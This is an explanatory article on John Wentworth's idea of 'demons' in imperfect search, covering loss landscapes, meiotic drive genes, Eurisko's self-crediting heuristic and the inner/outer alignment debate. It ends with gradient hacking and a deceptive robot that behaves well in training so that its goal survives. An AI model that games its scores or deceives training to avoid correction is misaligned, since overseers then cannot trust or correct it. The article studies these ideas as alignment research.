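# Demons in imperfect search: self-reinforcing patterns that steer an optimization process

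## What Wentworth means by a demon

In writing on AI safety, a demon is a pattern that exploits the blind spots of an optimization process, grows stronger by doing so, and eventually steers the process somewhere it would not otherwise have gone. The name in this sense comes from *Demons in Imperfect Search*, a short post that AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published on the forum LessWrong on 11 February 2020. An optimization process here means anything that searches among options and keeps the ones that score better, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. The worry is that such a process could produce patterns that nobody designed and that work against its objective.

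### Searching without seeing everything

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at its task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through a space of possible parameters. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates the slope of the loss at the current parameters, takes a small step downhill, and repeats.

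For example, a search might adjust a single parameter x to lower the loss f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x. At x = 2 the loss is 2 and the slope, 4x³ − 8x + 1, is 17, so the loss falls as x gets smaller. If each step is a hundredth of the slope, x moves to 1.83, then 1.72, then 1.64, and settles near 1.35, where the slope is zero and the loss is about −2.6. The loss is much lower, about −5.4, near x = −1.47, but small downhill steps can't get there because the search would have to climb by about 2.7 to cross a ridge that peaks near x = 0.13.

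The point at 1.35 is a local minimum, lower than everything near it but not the lowest point on the curve. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) gives the general rule that a learner converges towards a local minimum if its steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. Anyone can plot the curve for one parameter and see the mistake, but nobody can do this for billions. Practically every search of interest is therefore imperfect, meaning that it does not examine every option and can miss better ones.

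Nothing in this example is a demon yet, because the ridge existed before the search began and its height doesn't depend on where the search goes.

### The ball and the growing walls

Wentworth explains the idea with a fable about a ball rolling down a hilly surface in many dimensions. Random noise jostles the ball hard enough to carry it over small bumps. A steep drop lies just to one side, behind a bump that the ball should eventually clear. But the bump gets taller as the ball rolls along. Walls rise on both sides, and the path narrows, twists and flattens until the ball hardly descends.

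The bumps were accidental at first. Where two of them pushed the ball in different directions, the ball followed one, and that bump continued to shape its route. Over a long journey, the ball therefore ended up rolling beside the bumps that controlled it best. The path flattened for the same reason. A ball at the bottom of a hill can't descend any further, so a path that descends slowly leaves the ball some height for a sharp drop away from a competing wall.

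From this Wentworth draws a pattern with four parts:

1. There is an optimization process, in this case a variant of gradient descent.
2. Its search is imperfect. Gradient descent uses only local information, so a steep drop behind a nearby bump has no effect on it.
3. Something exploits the imperfection. High walls keep the drop out of reach.
4. In a rich enough search space, a feedback loop can appear that makes the exploitation more and more complete. A new optimization process comes into being, with goals quite different from those of the original. Wentworth gives this part the label "demon".

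One reader of the post complained that the fable doesn't explain why the demons are weak at first and strong later, or how they get to shape the hill. The complaint is fair, because when the training data are fixed, the loss surface is fixed too, so the demons can't change its shape. "The bump grew" can then only mean that the bump is taller farther along the route.

### Local minima, loops and selection

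Another commenter asked how these twisting walls differ from a plain crater that the ball rolls into and cannot leave. Wentworth gives no calculation, but extending the one-parameter example shows the difference.

Suppose that at each step noise throws the ball over a ridge of height h with probability e^(−2h). That probability is roughly 1 in 200 for the ridge of height 2.7, so with noise a local minimum like the shallow valley only delays the ball, perhaps by a few hundred steps.

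Now let the floor of the shallow valley slope gently down in a second direction, and let the ridge get 0.01 taller with each step the ball takes along the valley floor. The chance of escape then shrinks by about 2% per step, and the chances for all steps, even if the ball rolls forever, add up to only about 0.23. In about four runs out of five, the ball never escapes. The valley leads the ball to places where it is harder to escape, which makes a self-reinforcing loop even though the surface never changes. But there is still only one valley, so it has nothing to compete with.

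Competition needs many such valleys side by side. If their ridges start at the same height but grow at different rates, the ball stays for good on about four in five visits where the ridge gains 0.01 a step, and on about one in ten where it gains 0.001. A ball that wanders for long enough will probably end up between fast-growing ridges, however shallow the valley. Where it ends up then depends mostly on how well a valley holds it and very little on the valley's depth, even though gradient descent is meant only to find low points.

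Wentworth replied that he saw no inherent difference in shape between a demon's walls and a crater. He cares about whether a selection process is actually going on among the bumps. He calls such a process a secondary optimizer. The imperfect search gives rise to it, and it produces the demons. He was agnostic about how intelligent the demons are. The commenter then restated the point, saying that a search that merely gets stuck takes the first pit it falls into, or the first one that is big enough, whereas in the fable the ridges compete and the most effective one tends to win.

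A comment beneath the Alignment Newsletter's March 2020 summary of the post pointed out that ordinary local minima undergo a kind of selection too, because a search is likelier to end in a minimum that many starting points lead to. In the example, every start to the right of x = 0.13 leads to the worse valley, so a start drawn at random between −2 and 2 ends there about 47% of the time, whatever the depths of the two valleys. But this selection happens only once, at the start, and catching the ball does not enlarge the range of starts that lead to a valley, whereas in the fable, winning at one fork makes a bump likelier to win at the next. Selection therefore sets Wentworth's case apart from an ordinary local minimum only when combined with this self-reinforcing loop.

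One commenter objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimizer, so an explanation of demons has to show them making deliberate choices to reinforce themselves. The premise is right. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the howl reinforces itself, but no search takes place. But the explanation doesn't have to show deliberate choice. Natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings without deliberation, and Wentworth has a process of that sort in mind.

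Wentworth's definition requires a feedback loop, which the fourth part of the pattern names explicitly. It doesn't require a local minimum, since the ball in the fable slows down but never stops. He is vague about whether it requires selection. He treats selection as central in the comments, but the post goes from the feedback loop to the "whole new optimization process" in one step, as if the loop always came with an optimizer. He never settles whether a single loop without rivals would count. He also uses "demon" for the new process as a whole in the post and for the products of that process in the comments. It is clearer to call the patterns "demons" and the process that selects them the "secondary optimizer". In that usage, a demon need not search for anything. The newsletter's summarizer, Asya, read the post this way, writing that a demon "may or may not be an optimizer".

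Asya and Wentworth describe the direction of the push differently. Wentworth says the secondary optimizer consistently opposes the original one, and that the two are in effect playing a game in which one hides information from the other. Asya calls the push "orthogonal" to the objective, meaning that it neither helps nor hinders the objective directly. Opposition makes sense where the patterns draw on the same quantity that the search is using up, such as height in the fable or free energy in Wentworth's chemistry example. The valleys with growing ridges don't draw on any such quantity, and they keep the ball from deeper places only because those places happen to lie elsewhere.

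### When a demon could appear

Wentworth closes the post by asking when demons form. His examples, which range from metabolism to company managers, convince him that they do form, and in more than one narrow field. He suspects that the search space has to be fairly rich and have some structure. In the comments he adds that bumps that steer the ball now must tend to keep steering it later. On a surface of pure noise, where the height at one point is little help in predicting the height a short distance away, a bump that has steered the ball once is no more likely than any other to steer it again, and he thinks no demon would form.

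The valleys behave as he expects, since scrambling the height of the ridges at every step removes the loop. But the condition is far too broad as a test for demons. A smooth bowl has continuity but produces no demon, because a ball in it rolls straight to the bottom. Richness might exclude the bowl, but Wentworth does not say how much is needed. He asked whether the instability could be quantified and which parameters mattered, and when the reader pressed him on the mechanics, he conceded that "I don't have a good mathematical description of how these things pop up". He was also unsure which features of the environment were responsible. Nine days after the post, *Tessellating Hills*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, tried to produce a demon by running gradient descent on a function built for the purpose.

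The kind of search may matter as much as the terrain. One commenter wondered whether simulated annealing, which accepts some uphill moves early on and fewer later, would solve the problem. Wentworth expected demons in any imperfect optimizer, though he gave no argument for this broad claim. He thought their form would depend on what the optimizer "sees" and what would have to stay hidden from it.

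Another comment distinguished physical systems from algorithms. An organism or a company can lose resources to whatever exploits it, and those resources sustain the exploiter. An algorithm working through a dataset can return to a saved checkpoint, start again somewhere else or run many copies at once, so a demon can delay it but cannot trap it permanently. In the one-parameter example, five random starts would all miss the deeper valley only about 2% of the time. But somebody has to suspect that the search has gone wrong, and a run that still makes slow progress, like the ball on its flattened path, gives little reason for suspicion.

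### The older "daemon" and the list of AI risks

Alignment researchers already used a similar word, usually spelled "daemon", for something else. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Optimization daemons* applies it to an optimizer that emerges from a system under heavy optimization pressure. Its standard example is humanity, because natural selection optimized DNA so strongly that it produced brains with their own goals, which no longer reliably track the replication of DNA. In *Mesa-Optimization*, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom date the Arbital article to about 2016, but Wei Dai had raised a similar idea in 2003. They list "optimization daemon" and "inner optimizer" as earlier names for what is now called a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective.

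Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used the word in much this way in *Open question*. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relies on it. The search may find a daemon, a goal-directed agent that predicts well because, for example, it has worked out that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions, good predictions may no longer serve its goals, and it then gives whatever answers do. In the comments on the post, he distinguished daemons that do the task as a means to something else from daemons whose goal merely tends to produce success at the task, as a taste for food helped human ancestors leave offspring. He thought the second, accidental kind was much more likely and much easier to deal with.

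Christiano's daemon has goals, and the search selects it because it does the job well. Wentworth's demon may be just a wall, and it need not be good at the job because it lasts by keeping the search away from better options. Christiano was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis and that no real machine could run. He attributed the problem to too much computing power. A search that overlooks nothing could therefore still find a daemon in his sense, but it would not produce Wentworth's demons, which depend on flaws in the search.

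Readers have still confused the two. In *Old post writing on optimization daemons*, a LessWrong question from April 2021, someone asked for help finding a piece on "optimization daemons" that described narrow paths between walls of high loss. The asker thought it was probably by Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it was Wentworth's.

The entry on the list of AI risks at least distinguishes demons from inner optimizers. Wei Dai posted *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* in March 2019 with 26 items, hoping that if none of them came about, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone, as far as anyone could tell. Item 4 was "Inner optimizers". Four more items followed in June 2019, and Daniel Kokotajlo then offered to keep the list up to date. He had become its coauthor by late January 2020. On 11 March 2020, the day the newsletter's summary came out, the list gained "Demons in imperfect search", with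 the note "similar, but distinct from, inner optimizers" and a link to an illustration. It is the thirty-second item.

Its presence there is little evidence of how likely demons are. Dai explained that some items were subcategories or causes of others, and that an item mostly got its own number if it seemed important to highlight. Kokotajlo later admitted that he had made only one or two edits, far from the thorough accounting he had first imagined. The last dated additions are from August 2021. The note on demons is a single parenthesis that gives no reason for distinguishing them from inner optimizers.

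## Test cases from chemistry, genetics, companies and software

Wentworth supports the idea of demons with three examples: metabolism, "greedy genes" and company managers. A commenter added a computer program from the early 1980s. Each example has an outer search (the original optimization process), something the search misses and something that exploits the gap. The examples differ in whether selection favors exploiters that do this better, and genes are by far the best-documented case of such selection.

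### Metabolism

At constant temperature and pressure, a chemical reaction runs by itself only if it lowers the system's free energy, roughly the energy available to do work. Many reactions that would lower it hardly happen, because the molecules first have to pass through a strained arrangement with higher free energy. The extra free energy needed to reach that arrangement is called the activation barrier. Sugar in a bowl would release a lot of free energy by reacting with oxygen in the air, yet it keeps for years.

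An enzyme is a protein that gives the molecules a route with a lower barrier. It doesn't change the free energy of the starting materials or the products, only how fast one turns into the other. The speed depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature a reaction runs about ten times faster if its barrier drops by 5.7 kilojoules per mole, and about a million times faster if it drops by 34. The enzymes in a cell therefore largely determine which of the possible downhill reactions take place.

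In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, the outer search is the random jostling of molecules, which tends to settle in states of lower free energy but misses those behind high barriers. Some early chemicals happened to change the barriers in a way that produced more copies of themselves, which started a feedback loop. Evolution is the secondary optimizer, and cells and enzymes are its demons.

The part about evolution is sound. Cells with different enzymes compete, and enzyme variants spread when they help their cells leave more descendants, so selection has been improving how cells control barriers for billions of years. The part about early chemicals is a guess about the origin of life. Wentworth moves on from it with "The rest is natural history," but nobody knows which chemicals first copied themselves.

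It is also doubtful that life works against the search. Wentworth says that evolution's goals are often directly opposed to free-energy minimization because organisms conserve free energy for later. Fat and starch are examples. But a cell that digests sugar turns it into carbon dioxide and water far sooner than exposure to air would, and a plant that makes sugar uses up more free energy from sunlight than it stores. Life steers the descent in free energy, as a demon should, but there is little sign that it slows the descent overall.

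### Genes that reach more than half of the offspring

Biologists call Wentworth's greedy genes meiotic drivers. Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm, passes on one copy of each. If an organism has two variants of a gene, each normally gets into half of its eggs or sperm. With an even split, a variant can become more common only by luck or because its carriers survive and reproduce better. But the outer search, natural selection on organisms, doesn't ensure that the split is even. A driver gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm, so it can spread without benefiting its carriers.

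Wentworth places the random choice between variants at fertilization, but drivers act earlier, biasing the outcome while eggs and sperm form or while sperm compete to reach the egg. This error does not affect his argument.

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a gene can get into more than the usual half of the offspring. Female meiosis in maize yields four cells, only one of which becomes the egg. A variant of chromosome 10 gets into 70 to 83% of the offspring because motor proteins pull it quickly towards the position where the egg forms. In the fungus *Podospora*, some genes make both a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays inside the spores with the gene, so the other spores die.

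The t haplotype of the house mouse is a more elaborate poison-antidote system. A haplotype is a set of gene variants that offspring inherit together, and this one covers about a third of chromosome 17. Males with one copy pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, while females pass it to the usual half. *Bypassing Mendel’s First Law* explains that these males make equal numbers of sperm with and without the t haplotype, but the sperm without it thrash and make little progress. At least four of the haplotype's genes are active before meiosis, early enough for their products to affect every sperm. The antidote forms late and stays in the sperm that have the t haplotype, partly restoring their ability to swim.

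Mice with two copies of the t haplotype die before birth or are sterile, depending on the version. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports experiments in which litters fell from seven pups to four when both parents carried a lethal version. If the father passes it on 90% of the time and the mother half of the time, 45% of their embryos get two copies, which would reduce a litter of seven to about four.

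### How a harmful gene spreads

Suppose carriers of a rare driver pass it to a share k of their offspring but have only 1 − c times the usual number of offspring. In a population of constant size the average parent has two offspring, so an ordinary variant leaves 2 × ½ = 1 copy of itself per generation. The driver leaves 2k(1 − c) copies. If it drives only in males, half of its carriers pass it on at the rate k and the other half at the rate ½, so it leaves (1 − c)(k + ½) copies.

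With k = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the results are 1.44 for the driver that works in both sexes and 1.12 for the one that works only in males. Even the male-only driver becomes ten times as common in about 20 generations, although each carrier has a fifth fewer offspring. An ordinary variant that reduced offspring by the same fraction would multiply by 0.8 each generation and soon disappear. The reduction would have to exceed about 29% to stop the male-only driver, and about 44% to stop the other.

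In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) derive a condition equivalent to 2k(1 − c) > 1 and show that if one copy of the driver harms the organism as much as two, the driver goes on to replace the normal variant completely. Every organism then suffers the harm, and the driver loses its advantage because there is no normal variant left to displace. The t haplotype can't replace the normal variant completely because of its effects in mice with two copies. In most populations, fewer than about 30% of mice carry it.

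So far the driver only exploits the search. In Wentworth's pattern, a feedback loop should also make the exploitation more complete, and there is good evidence that this happens with drivers. Theory predicts that stronger drivers outcompete weaker ones (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019, *Ancient gene drives*). The fruit fly driver *Segregation Distorter*, which kills sperm that lack it, has acquired at least three enhancers, gene variants on the same chromosome that strengthen the drive. Losing any one of them weakens it (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*). Once a driver is common, a neighbouring variant that strengthens it also gets a larger share of the offspring, so the driver's success leads to selection for stronger drive, which is a secondary optimizer in Wentworth's sense.

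### Recombination and suppressors

Organisms have defences that the ball in Wentworth's fable lacks. One is recombination, in which paired chromosomes exchange stretches of DNA during meiosis. This can separate the poison from the antidote, and *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* describes the resulting "suicide" combinations, in which a chromosome carries both the driver and the sequence that the driver attacks. Selection therefore favours drivers that recombine less. Many sit inside inversions, which are reversed stretches of DNA that rarely recombine with the normal version. The t haplotype has several inversions. In the long run, harmful mutations build up in these regions, because selection is worse at removing them from DNA that doesn't recombine.

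The comparison is relevant to gradient hacking, in which a model, or part of one, influences how gradient descent changes it. The model might do this as part of a plan, but a circuit might also persist because any change to it raises the loss, which would be closer to meiotic drive. Gradient descent has no direct equivalent of recombination to break up groups of parameters that protect one another. However, Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, state the rule that such elements need sex and outbreeding to spread. In an asexual lineage, a harmful driver has no rival variants to displace and declines along with its carriers. A process without genetic mixing or an equivalent therefore lacks a defence against demons, but it also lacks one of the ways they can spread.

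Suppressors are the other main defence. Genes elsewhere in the genome are harmed by a driver without gaining from it, so selection favours variants that switch it off. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022) shows that selection can also favour suppressors close to the driver. Chang and colleagues crossed 90 fly strains from North Carolina with a *Segregation Distorter* chromosome that practically all offspring inherit when nothing resists it. More than half of the strains had suppressors. Males with the driver averaged 225 offspring if they had one strong suppressor and 104 if they lacked it. In another fruit fly species, a driver spread from southeast Africa to Egypt in about two decades, and Price and colleagues report that suppressors followed within years.

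Scott and West argue that a driver can cause its own removal by growing stronger. Their model covers elements that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Selection on the distorter increases the distortion until it reduces the organism's fitness more than a suppressor would. A suppressor then spreads, and the loop ends. This does not always happen. The t haplotype is probably more than a million years old, and biologists know of no suppressor for it. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers readily provoke suppressors and others don't.

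### When a gene favours sons

Wentworth's own example is a gene that biases its carriers towards having sons, until the population has so few females that the species dies out. A commenter doubted this, because selection against the gene should grow stronger as males become more common. The objection is right for most genes. Every child has one mother and one father, so when males outnumber females, the average son has fewer children than the average daughter. A gene on an ordinary chromosome is then passed on less if it biases its carriers towards sons.

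The commenter's eventual answer was that the gene can sit on the Y chromosome. Fathers pass the Y only to sons, so daughters can't spread the gene, however scarce females are. The scarcity reduces the offspring of all males equally, so the driving Y keeps its advantage over the normal Y. The X and Y also hardly recombine, so suicide combinations don't form.

In *How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests*, Godfray, North and Burt (2017) calculate the effect of a Y chromosome that destroys a fraction e of the sperm carrying an X. If males with this Y are as fertile as other males, they pass it to 1/(2 − e) of their offspring. This is always more than half, so the Y spreads until no other Y is left. With e = 0.9, 91% of offspring are sons, and the population can hold steady only if the average female has eleven surviving offspring.

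Researchers have made Y drive work in laboratory mosquitoes, but *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* notes that few natural cases are known. A driver that wipes out its population disappears with it, so biologists mostly see milder ones. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, found a driver on the fruit fly's X chromosome whose mechanism spares half of the Y-bearing sperm it could have damaged. Extinction is therefore a possible but not the usual result of the loop.

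### Managers and Eurisko

In Wentworth's business example, a company searches for profit by trying what its people suggest, and managers choose the suggestions that make them look good. Some of these choices, such as changing how the company evaluates its managers, make looking good an even worse guide to profit, so the pattern reinforces itself. Wentworth names no company and gives no data. The story is plausible, but it is an analogy. It also leaves out selection, though one could add it by supposing that managers who look good are promoted and then set the standards for others. Even then, because managers can plan, the example would not show that patterns without intentions behave the same way.

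The program the commenter brought up was Eurisko, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each a score called Worth. Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first heuristics it invented soon had nearly the highest possible score, 999. Whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code. He eventually protected a small part of the code from them.

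The commenter came to doubt that this was a demon. They guessed that if Lenat had let Eurisko run forever, it would have stayed stuck with this heuristic and nothing would have outcompeted it, which would make the heuristic only a local optimum. The doubt seems justified, because although Eurisko ranked its heuristics against one another and so had the basis for a selection process, Lenat's account of the episode doesn't include a series of heuristics that got better at crediting themselves.

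The heuristic also exploited the scoring, not the limits of the search. A program that examined every possible heuristic would still have ranked this one near the top. The case of the managers is similar, since a company that considered every proposal would still choose badly if it judged them by appearances. Wentworth's demons are supposed to depend on an imperfect search, but a perfect search would not help much in these two cases.

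### Whether demons oppose the outer search

The genetic evidence counts against Wentworth's view that the secondary optimizer is "consistently opposed" to the original one. A driver conflicts with the rest of the genome over which genes get into the next generation, but it doesn't benefit from its carrier's poor health. Scott and West point out that selection on *Segregation Distorter* itself acts against any harm it does to the fly as a whole.

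Some selfish elements do little harm or are even useful. Transposable elements, pieces of DNA that copy or move themselves around the genome, often land where they disrupt nothing. Vertebrate immune systems assemble antibody genes with machinery that came from one of these elements. Some fungi carry nonessential extra chromosomes, which can contain genes that help the fungus.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured such a benefit directly in *A toxin-antidote selfish element increases fitness of its host*. The worm *C. elegans* has a gene whose toxin kills embryos that lack the antidote. The researchers disabled the toxin gene in self-fertilizing worms, where it has no rival variant to kill. The altered worms had 6% fewer offspring, and worms with the working gene outcompeted them with a relative fitness of 1.06. Repairing the gene removed the difference. These are laboratory results, and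 the benefit may not hold in the wild.

The known cases probably exaggerate the conflict too. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* suggests that harmless or helpful drivers go unnoticed because they quickly spread to the whole population, which leaves no uneven split to observe. A new driver is still more likely to do harm than good, because a random change to how an organism makes eggs or sperm will damage the process more often than improve it. For genes, then, the Alignment Newsletter's word "orthogonal" is more accurate than "opposed", although an orthogonal push can still be very harmful.

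## How demons relate to inner alignment

The list of AI risks separates demons from inner optimizers with good reason, since the two survive training in different ways.

Training keeps a mesa-optimizer because it performs well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues stress that the term means the whole network that does the searching, not a smaller agent that emerges inside it.

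A small model shows when training would favour such a network. Suppose a task involves N kinds of situation, each needing its own way of acting. Training has a fixed P bits of selection, each of which halves the number of candidates. Building a network that does x bits of its own searching uses f(x) of those bits. The rest go into tuning the network's fixed habits and are split evenly across the N situations. The network's search adds x bits in each situation, so each gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits, and training should favour the x that makes this total largest.

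Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of optimization. It uses x bits to build a search process into the network, which then contributes √x bits in every situation. It divides the remaining bits equally among N situations, tuning the network's behaviour in each. The total per situation is highest when x is N²/4. With two situations, search contributes 1 bit in each and tuning about 500. With sixty, search contributes 30 and tuning fewer than 2. Varied tasks therefore favour networks that search. Tic-tac-toe does not, because a few fixed rules are enough to play it perfectly.

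A demon doesn't have to help with the task. It persists because the search fails to remove it, just as a greedy gene persists even though its carriers have fewer offspring. Asya concluded in the Alignment Newsletter that demons could cause failures even on a narrow task where a network gains no advantage from doing its own search. This fits Wentworth's guess that demons need a rich search space, because training searches over parameters, and a network with a narrow task can still have billions of them. The argument removes a reason to think narrow tasks are safe, but it isn't evidence that demons appear in them.

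The same thing can also be both a demon and an inner optimizer. In the comments on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth called cells and enzymes inner optimizers of the secondary optimizer, and he expected the 2019 paper to describe that relationship fairly well. A cell is a demon relative to the chemical search for low free energy, but relative to evolution it is an ordinary product of selection for good performance.

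### Wentworth's argument from perfect search

Hubinger and colleagues split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means that a mesa-optimizer's own objective matches the training objective. In October 2020 Wentworth argued, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, that most of what people called inner alignment failures had little to do with mesa-optimizers. The argument, in the form he settled on after discussion, has three premises:

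1. The objective is right, so a system that does best on it does what people want.
2. Good performance in training carries over to deployment, when people actually use the system.
3. Optimization is complete, so training finds a system that does best on the objective.

If all three hold, the system is aligned, whether or not it does any searching itself. The objective can be wrong, or performance can fail to carry over, even when there is no mesa-optimizer. Wentworth concluded that mesa-optimizers add a separate problem only where they exploit flaws in the outer search, as in his examples of his own demons and greedy genes. He called inner alignment "a conceptually easy problem" because the solution is to optimize fully, but said it is hard in practice because nobody can do that.

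Wentworth illustrated the argument with evolution. A virus that spreads well among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread badly on the mainland. The virus doesn't search for anything, so the failure comes entirely from the change of environment. Wentworth put birth control in the same category. Human ancestors had no access to birth control, so wanting it didn't reduce their number of offspring, and even a perfect search for fitness in their environment could have left the desire in place. Masturbation is different because it was always available. He thought it probably reduced fitness, but too slightly for evolution to remove it quickly. Because he thought a perfect search would have removed it, he counted it as a true inner alignment failure.

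A commenter doubted the biology, guessing that masturbation might make future children healthier by clearing out old sperm. Even if Wentworth is right about the cost, the example doesn't fit his conclusion, because masturbation survives an imperfect search without making the search worse. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility for neural networks. Gradient descent can reach a network only through nearly continuous improvement, so it might settle on a misaligned mesa-optimizer if no such path leads to anything better. Incomplete optimization is therefore broader than exploitation, and only some of its failures are demons.

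### What Ngo and Hubinger objected to

The first version of Wentworth's post included the second premise in the definition of outer alignment. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that deployment always differs from training. Most plausible disasters, he argued, involve an AI that gains access to something it lacked in training, so practically every disaster would count as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that training only had to handle the differences that matter, which he thought possible, and that the two environments didn't have to be identical. To show how broad the definition was, another commenter gave the example of marking every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, which would in effect change the objective from "be aligned" to "be aligned during training".

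Ngo preferred to call bad behaviour an outer alignment problem if the reward function, or a natural extension of it, would reward that behaviour highly. He would call it an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its own goals, and otherwise merely a lack of robustness. Wentworth answered that his argument still held under these definitions, because either training rewarded the bad behaviour and the objective was wrong, or it didn't and training failed to optimize.

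That answer overlooks a case from the 2019 paper. An agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for anything red gets a perfect score in training, but in a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, it goes to the furniture. The objective was right, since only reaching a door was rewarded, and optimization was complete, since the score could not be improved. Only the second premise is false. Wentworth accepted in the same discussion that this premise could be separate from outer alignment, and the revised argument lists it separately.

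Hubinger objected that Wentworth had misread his definition. For Hubinger, outer alignment depends only on the objective. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it would be aligned, given perfect training and unlimited data, including everything the model meets in deployment. A model that behaves well only until deployment would do badly on some of that data, so it would not be optimal. Hubinger therefore never counts deception as an outer alignment failure, whereas Wentworth always does if the deceptive model is optimal in training.

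Wentworth replied that unlimited data doesn't settle what is optimal. Suppose many patients have identical MRI scans, and 60% of them have cancer in the training data but 40% do in the hospital that uses the system. The best answer for that scan changes, however much data there is. He suggested judging models on the deployment data instead. Hubinger similarly proposed that in reinforcement learning, a model would have to be optimal in the environment it actually encounters.

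In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020), Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the broader requirement that a model's apparent goal still fits the training objective in new situations. By these definitions, the maze agent fails at objective robustness, but it fails at inner alignment only if it finds its way by searching. Hubinger also agreed with Wentworth that generalization can fail without a mesa-optimizer.

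Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides accept that a system can do perfectly in training and go wrong afterwards, but they disagree about what to call it. Wentworth made the same point when he offered to replace "inner alignment" with "silly beans", since his argument didn't depend on the term.

The disagreement is also substantive. For Wentworth's conclusion to hold, mesa-optimizers must add nothing to the danger when generalization fails. Showing that generalization can fail without them is not enough. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer can stay competent in a new environment while pursuing the wrong thing, which is usually worse than a system that merely stops working. Wentworth could reply that a solution to bad generalization would deal with both problems. A complete solution would, but with a partial one it still matters whether the remaining errors come from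 a system that plans.

### The exchange with Demski

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, reopened the question in May 2021 with *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He thought the central problem was that nobody could show that training would not produce a harmful mesa-optimizer. He argued that a rich space of possible models contains some harmful mesa-optimizers. A powerful search keeps only models that score very well, but in his view these will include some of the harmful ones.

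Demski argued that preferring simple models doesn't necessarily exclude mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer needs goals and a planning method on top of its knowledge of the world, but if the world contains people with goals and plans, a model that predicts it well has to describe such things anyway. His worry doesn't depend on any flaw in the search, and a more thorough search would not remove it.

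Wentworth replied that manipulation of an imperfect search should be considered *the* inner alignment problem. His main example was of a different problem, one with the objective, though it looks like a hostile agent inside the model. Dr Nefarious knows that a model will predict his actions, and he wants to influence whoever reads the prediction. If the model predicts him accurately, he can choose his actions for their effect on the reader, but a prediction that doesn't depend on what he will do is useless. Wentworth pointed out that a better search wouldn't help, because people first have to decide what they want a model to do in such a case.

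He also argued that an objective has no meaning apart from its data. Swapping "true" and "false" in an image classifier's objective has the same effect as swapping them in the image labels. So the right objective has to include the right data and, if the method uses a prior (the probabilities assigned to hypotheses before any evidence), the right prior. If all of these are right, the best-scoring model is aligned by definition, and only the search can still go wrong.

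Demski didn't see why a problem couldn't be both inner and outer. He also thought Wentworth's picture fitted only optimization with a well-defined score, whereas machine learning is usually what he called optimization under uncertainty. Developers want good results on data they don't have yet, so they lower the loss on the data they do have and add penalties for complexity. They often stop early because lowering the loss further would make the model worse on new data, so they don't want to optimize the training loss completely.

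This is a strong reply to the idea that inner alignment is conceptually easy. Wentworth's premises can still be stated for an ideal score that covers every future situation, but nobody can calculate that score, and training doesn't use it. So his advice to optimize fully applies to an objective developers don't have.

They came closer to agreement on the rest. Demski observed that everyone agreed the prior had to be right and differed only over whether to classify this as "inner" or "outer". He was unsure whether getting the objective right, in the ordinary sense, would remove harmful mesa-optimizers from the prior. Ordinary statistical tools measure a prior's average error, whereas he was worried about rare but catastrophic errors. Wentworth thought it plausible that handling uncertainty could be separated from specifying goals, but he was partly confused and partly unconvinced about optimization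 under uncertainty.

How researchers picture the problem affects what they work on. Wentworth wanted search algorithms without exploitable weaknesses, while Demski wanted formal arguments that training will not produce harmful models. Such arguments would be needed even if the search were flawless.

Alex Turner doubted that splitting alignment into inner and outer problems was useful. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argued that a loss function is better seen as a chisel that shapes a model than as a statement of what the model should want. He pointed out that humans did not get their values by faithfully adopting some grading procedure. Wentworth's argument is compatible with this, because his three premises are sufficient for alignment but he doesn't show that they are necessary. If Turner is right, a pattern that pulls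 a model away from its training objective is not necessarily harmful.

### Gradient hacking

Hubinger introduced the term "gradient hacking" in an October 2019 post of the same name, four months before Wentworth's post on demons. He used it to describe a deceptive mesa-optimizer deliberately influencing how gradient descent changes it.

The 2019 paper explains the motive with a robot that runs a course five times. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. To choose the second plan, the robot must care about what happens after the next update, understand what training rewards, and expect the threat of change to end.

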